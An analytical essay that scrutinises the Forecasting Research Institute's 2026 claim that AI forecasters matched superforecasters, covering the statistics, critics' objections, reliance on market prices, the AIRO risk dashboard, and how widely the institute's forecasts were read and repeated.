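In July 2026, FRI announced that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, ten months before the date in its latest projection. The announcement came in a post responding to Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and gave three pieces of evidence. Systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also ahead of superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had managed before. And 17 entries were ahead of them on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and shows results about ten days after a system enters.

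The preliminary results are the weakest of these. Three of the 17 entries came from one company, Torchcast, so they are not all separate successes, and early leads don't always last. Good Judgment had noted that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March, but only one was still there in mid-April. FRI addressed this kind of concern in advance by citing its own analysis, which suggests that early rankings are fairly stable.

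The overall result is based on p-values. Cassi's was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The data therefore give no good reason to think Cassi is worse, but they don't show that it is equally good. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will typically give 12 heads in 20 flips, but a fair coin gives 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so a test on that result would not detect the bias.

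To show equality, FRI would have to choose the largest gap it considers unimportant and show that every plausible gap is smaller. It gives no such limit in the post. Under FRI's definition, parity is easier to reach with less data, because a small sample makes real differences harder to detect. The p-values for xAI (0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (0.14) are also much weaker support for parity than Cassi's, although FRI puts all three companies in the same category.

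FRI included serious caveats. It had last collected superforecasts in 2024, the statistical method for linking those forecasts to newer questions becomes less reliable over time, and the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than surpassing them. The word "likely" in the headline reflects these doubts. FRI's announcement on X was less cautious, beginning, "For the first time, several AI models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters." Good Judgment called this "clickbait" and complained that most casual readers would miss the caveats further down the thread.

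### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after FRI's post, argues that the AI systems kept improving while the human scores still dated from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although trials have shown that teams are more accurate than individuals. In its April critique, Good Judgment estimated that about eight superforecasters answered each question, compared with 16 or more in even its simplest commercial projects.

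The missing teamwork is a good objection, because matching superforecasters who work separately is easier than matching a team that can argue and revise. The lack of updating matters less, because AI entrants also give only one forecast for each market question in a round. The age of the baseline would matter most if the 2024 questions had been unusually hard or easy in ways the adjustment misses. Dominus tested this for the market questions and found that the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' expected score by only 0.0006.

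Newer evidence comes from live competitions in which Metaculus regularly puts a team of its best human forecasters, its "Pros", against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same new questions. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads as a sign that humans were still ahead. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The latest gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove equality either, but it makes it hard to attribute FRI's result to an old baseline alone. Pros still took the top four individual places.

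Good Judgment's second complaint was about the questions. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about new, one-off events. Yet two of its examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these "dataset questions in market clothing" because forecasters can rely largely on sports or climate records to answer them. Cassi's first place on market questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting war or diplomacy.

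Good Judgment also pointed out that FRI no longer mentioned GPT-4.5's copying, and asked whether the new leading models were copying too. It cited a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, partly because it relied on market-based sources. The company said superforecasters did beat the market on these decisions. A test on one central bank covers too few decisions to show much about forecasting in general.

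### Did anyone beat the market?

Dominus addressed the copying question in August 2026 by comparing 527 forecasters with the market price. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. The two that came close were Cassi, with an adjusted score of −0.0220, and the superforecasters, with −0.0173. Each beat the market when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

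Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve to be tested alone, because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled them out. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the beginning. FRI singled out Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so it may have been selected partly by luck.

FRI's scoring uses the price on the day forecasts are due, about ten days newer than the one in the prompt. This made the test harder than Dominus implies by describing the 442 as worse than "the price they were handed". Copying the older price would give a Brier Index of about 70.9%. Cassi scored 76.6% and the superforecasters 75.6%, so copying alone explains neither result. But three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying the older price would have. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a market price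 of 36% was "about right".

Ordinary models forecast much better when they see the market price. FRI's own test models scored 68.1% on market questions with the price and 51.5% without it, hardly better than answering 50% every time. FRI told Dominus that it scores tournament entrants against the latest price because they have tools and could look it up. It also said it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, which it had recommended in October for judging models without this help.

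The analysis also explains why the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell between April and August, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led by 80.3% to 75.8%. By August, they were behind Cassi by 75.6% to 76.6%. Before calculating the index, FRI adds the average difficulty of all market questions to everyone's adjusted score, and this average had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved. Without this step, the best AI entrant went from about 0.002 worse than the market in April to 0.022 better in August, so the superforecasters lost their lead because of better AI. Dominus suggests publishing the copier's score on the leaderboard so that readers can see what a forecaster adds to the price.

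### From a benchmark to catastrophe forecasts

On 11 September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four AI models forecast catastrophes and other harms. The announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), includes a section on why anyone should trust the forecasts, where FRI writes that an AI model "reached parity with superforecasters" on ForecastBench in July. FRI omits the word "likely", which appears in the title of the post it links to. Elsewhere in the announcement, and on the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) page, FRI writes more cautiously that the best models "approach" superforecaster accuracy.

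These are the forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity:

| By | Median of four AI models | Median LEAP expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The experts' figures are the overall estimates missing from the Wave 9 post. FRI notes that it asked the experts a similar but not identical question.

The parity result gives readers little reason to believe one column over the other. Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind built the systems that FRI named in July. The four models on AIRO are GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. FRI chose them for their general capabilities, not their forecasting records. They are newer than the models Cassi described using in January and may be just as accurate, but the July result doesn't show this. ForecastBench has also tested forecasts mainly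 over weeks and months, and nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then.

The models' forecasts for 2050 also differ, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5), which is below the median expert's forecast, to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). FRI runs AIRO weekly to track changes in risk, but it selects the four models from those with the highest capability scores. When a new model replaces an old one, the headline number could change even if the risk has not.

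FRI limits its claims. It writes that parity gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may be state of the art, cautions that AIRO's forecasts are of a different kind, and calls automated forecasting a "supplement" to asking people. It describes its policy forecasts as preliminary.

One of AIRO's features depends on conditional forecasting, a skill that AI systems may lack. FRI asks the models how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected, and their 2030 estimate rises by a factor of 1.42. For *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) spoke to FRI staff about conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The staff thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at this task, and were preparing a better test. Alexander also notes that AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress,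 just as human ones have. In the summer of 2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Forecasters who make this mistake may also misjudge AI's risks.

Other writers have repeated the July claim with different degrees of care. In August, de Neufville wrote that AI had "probably" reached parity, and defined this as being statistically indistinguishable. In an article of 19 November, Alexander cited FRI's July post, along with results from the Metaculus Cup, to support the statement that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance". FRI had promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline, but Alexander mentions no results from it.

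## Whom has this work reached?

FRI collects forecasts so that people can use them in decisions, but they can see or repeat one without acting on it. Votes, likes and view counts give a rough idea of how many people saw FRI's work, while articles and essays show who repeated it and how accurately. Evidence that a forecast changed a decision is harder to get, because somebody has to name the forecast as a reason for doing something they would not otherwise have done.

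### Direct readers

By late March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had 17 posts on the EA Forum. Their median score was 34 points, but a few did much better:

| EA Forum post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk | March 2024 | 196 | 25 |
| XPT announcement | July 2023 | 161 | 35 |
| XPT forecasts on AI risk | July 2023 | 100 | 21 |
| LEAP launch | November 2025 | 81 | 12 |
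| Biosecurity risks from language models | July 2025 | 10 | 0 |

The biosecurity post came last even though the possible two- to fivefold rise in epidemic risk was one of FRI's more alarming results. In late March, the LEAP launch was still FRI's newest forum post, although FRI had published several Substack posts after it.

A score of 196 reflects both upvotes and downvotes, with more weight given to votes from established users, so it isn't a count of people who liked the post. Substack likes work differently, so the two sites' numbers aren't comparable. In early May 2026, Reletter showed 83 reactions to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) post on the economic effects of AI, 24 to the one on the Brier Index, 14 to the one on robotics and 13 to the one on geopolitics. One copy of FRI's Wave 8 post on AI timelines had 27 likes. Somebody also submitted that post to Hacker News, a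 discussion site popular with programmers, where it got one point and no comments. None of these numbers include people who read the email without responding.

The Forecasting Research Institute had 3,522 followers on X, according to an unofficial copy of its profile. The copy also shows "229K" beside an October 2025 post about ForecastBench. If that is the number of views, it is about 65 times the institute's follower count, so most views probably came from people who didn't follow it. But X counts a view even when somebody scrolls past the post.

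### Forecasting and AI safety readers

The most popular FRI post on the forum was about an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree examine their differences together. FRI recruited 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their minds. FRI also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might bring the groups closer. The best of these would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

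The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90%. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. But the 1,000-year question also covered disasters that kill half of humanity and greatly reduce wellbeing, so the longer period only partly explains the sceptics' jump from 0.1% to 30%.

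Six months later, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published *#200*, a nearly three-hour interview with Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. Karger argued that debates about AI policy assume the risks are large enough to matter, but that people seldom state the probability they start from. With a shared set of numbers, people can explain why they are more or less worried than FRI's respondents, even if both groups of respondents are wrong. He compared this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

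The comparison with inflation forecasts is good for describing disagreement, but economists soon find out what inflation was, while no one could score a forecast of extinction after it happened. Karger acknowledged that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. He also made a slip that shows how easily people can confuse what these numbers refer to. Early in the interview, he gave 6% and 1% as the experts' and superforecasters' estimates for human extinction from any cause, but later he gave the same numbers for extinction caused by AI.

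Scott Alexander has reached more people than the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) own newsletter, at least judging by likes. His July 2026 essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, had 455 likes and 292 comments. He relied mainly on results from Metaculus, and FRI opened its parity post that month by responding to him, so the essay's influence on what FRI wrote about is clearer than FRI's influence on the essay.

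The November essay draws more on FRI's work. After talking to its staff, Alexander described some of FRI's unfinished research. One project addresses the difference between a conditional forecast and a causal one. Suppose forecasters expect a weaker economy if the Democrats win an election. The Democrats might cause the weakness, or an economy that is already weak might help them win. FRI is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real election. The same problem affects LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, so the project could eventually help people interpret FRI's surveys as well as its tests of AI.

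Epoch AI also lists ForecastBench among the AI benchmarks it follows. Epoch AI takes the scores from FRI's public leaderboard, so the listing brings the results to more readers but doesn't independently confirm them.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville is one reader who changed his mind. In 2025, he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close. He cited FRI's parity announcement, along with AI's success at open problems in mathematics and the results of Metaculus competitions. He also works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he had other ways of learning how good they had become.

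### The economic forecasts

FRI's post on the economic effects of AI was easily the most popular of the four that Reletter listed. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. FRI also built an online tool that lets readers enter their own forecasts and share a picture comparing them with the economists'.

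The post's main message was that economists expect AI to improve greatly by 2030, while GDP growth, productivity and employment stay close to historical trends. The economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build.

"Close to historical trends" is right when the comparison is with past growth. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, and the US economy grew by 2.4% in 2025. But as Karger and colleagues note in the paper's abstract, governments and private forecasters typically expect only 1.7% in the long run. Over 25 years, the difference adds up:

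1.025²⁵ ÷ 1.017²⁵ ≈ 1.22

The economists' forecast therefore implies an economy about 22% larger than the usual long-run forecast does. FRI uses a similar gap, 25%, to show how much rapid AI progress could matter. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall to 58%, while the Congressional Budget Office projects about 62% for 2050. FRI gives these comparisons further down, but someone who reads only the headings could conclude that economists expect AI to make little difference.

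The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050, only 55% of adults in the labour force, and the richest tenth of Americans holding 80% of the country's wealth. The economists were very unsure, with an 80% range for growth of 1% to 7%.

Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports on his technology blog that Ben Casselman, the chief economics correspondent of the New York Times, cited the paper in an article about economists who now take AI's threat to jobs more seriously. Wladawsky-Berger's own summary of the paper has a mistake. He writes that respondents predicted AI progress "by choosing among three scenarios", and then gives 39% for economists under slow progress. Each economist gave a probability to every scenario, and 39% is the average for slow progress, but readers will naturally think that 39% of the economists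 chose it. He does quote the correct description a few paragraphs later. FRI made the reverse mistake with LEAP, when it presented a predicted share of votes as a probability.

### The press

Two outlets repeated FRI's original description of the 23% figure, which FRI later corrected. The Economist reported on LEAP in November 2025, and a NetEase user reposted the article with a Chinese translation under the title *新项目揭秘*. According to the article, the average expert saw a one-in-five chance of "powerful AI", in Dario Amodei's sense, by 2030. LEAP had not asked about Amodei's concept. FRI had written only that its rapid scenario matched some of company leaders' predictions.

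Gizmodo went further in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, writing that experts gave the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening" and treating the rapid scenario as roughly equivalent to superintelligence. These outlets followed FRI in calling the number a chance. They were partly responsible for applying it to the companies' claims rather than FRI's scenario, but FRI had encouraged this by putting the two side by side.

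The Economist also reported that 2% of American work hours were AI-assisted in September 2025, compared with the 18% that experts predicted for 2030. FRI's starting point was about 4% in November 2024. Use is unlikely to have halved in ten months, so the figures probably come from different measures. The forecast is a ninefold increase from The Economist's figure but only a little more than fourfold from FRI's.

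Both outlets also gave readers good reasons to doubt the forecasters. The Economist described an earlier FRI study in which forecasters and biologists guessed when AI would match a team of virologists at a difficult task. Their guesses ranged from 2030 to 2034, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. Gizmodo reported that in 2022, experts had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. AI won gold in July 2025. Gizmodo also quoted experts who were cautious because they thought unexpected bottlenecks would slow AI down.

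Wladawsky-Berger found LEAP through The Economist's article. His post about it first gives FRI's corrected wording, but later, when comparing experts with company leaders, he returns to the old reading and writes that experts see "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. He may have done so because he needed a probability for the comparison.

QOSHE's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) preserves a Vox headline that ended with "They were all wrong." The Vox article appeared three days after FRI's report on the XPT's accuracy. If the article was about the XPT, the headline was too harsh. For example, experts had given a 43.5% chance to one of the AI results that occurred, which is too uncertain a forecast to call simply wrong.

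FRI also reaches newspapers directly. In its Wave 4 post, it told readers about an essay Tetlock had written for Bloomberg.

The most careful of these articles is Tim Harford's column on ForecastBench, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Harford reported that the best AI systems scored 68.8 on the Brier Index and superforecasters 68.9. He explained the scale with examples and relayed the main caveats about the 2024 human baseline and FRI's adjustment for difficulty.

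Harford left out how heavily some AI systems had relied on market prices. He also described 68.9 as the score of "the typical superforecaster", when it is the score of the superforecasters' median forecast. This description made the AI result sound less impressive than it was, because a median usually beats most individuals, so an AI system that matches it has probably done better than the typical superforecaster. His main objection to relying on AI would apply even if the systems were perfect. People learn from making forecasts, and in Tetlock's own research, forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation among participants.

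### Policymakers

Among LEAP's 119 AI policy experts, the best-represented organisations included the Brookings Institution, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. Governments might well consult these experts, whose role in LEAP is to supply forecasts, but their membership doesn't show that they or anybody else use the results.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, both issued the economic paper as a working paper in March 2026. Karger is an economist at the Chicago Fed, and the bank's version has a disclaimer on its cover that the opinions of Karger and colleagues do not necessarily reflect those of the Federal Reserve. Publication by the bank makes the paper easier for officials to find and cite, but it doesn't mean that the bank agrees with the forecasts or uses them.

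The paper does address choices a government could make. FRI asked respondents about six policies, and almost 72% of the economists supported paying to retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation. Wladawsky-Berger calls retraining the consensus choice but leaves out that the economists gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. A policymaker could also misread FRI's statement that economists viewed a universal basic income "the most negatively". That is true of its predicted effect on the workforce, which would shrink by two percentage points. But more economists opposed a tax on AI's electricity use (46%) and guaranteed government jobs (57%) than opposed a basic income (38%).

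None of the writers and outlets discussed here reports that anyone decided anything differently because of FRI's forecasts. A citation in a government report or speech wouldn't be enough to show this, because officials often cite research that supports what they had already decided.

Karger has been fairly modest about this. In the 2024 interview, he said that governments use forecasts all the time, such as an index of retail sales he helps produce for the Chicago Fed, but he saw less evidence that people's subjective forecasts about world events were useful yet. He thought a policymaker could more easily rely on analysts who explain their reasoning than on a number from a group of strangers, which helps explain why FRI collects so many written rationales. A year later, The Economist reported his hope that LEAP's methods would eventually be used alongside the standard economic research in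 his day job, which suggests they weren't yet.

Alexander expects AI safety groups to act on forecasts sooner than governments. He writes that politicians are hard to convince, but that effective altruists and the closely related rationalists are easy to convince and could use AI forecasts when they award grants. But he was not easily convinced himself. In July, he asked two companies' AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause into which his movement was putting much of its money and energy. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and he kept hoping for the treaty.
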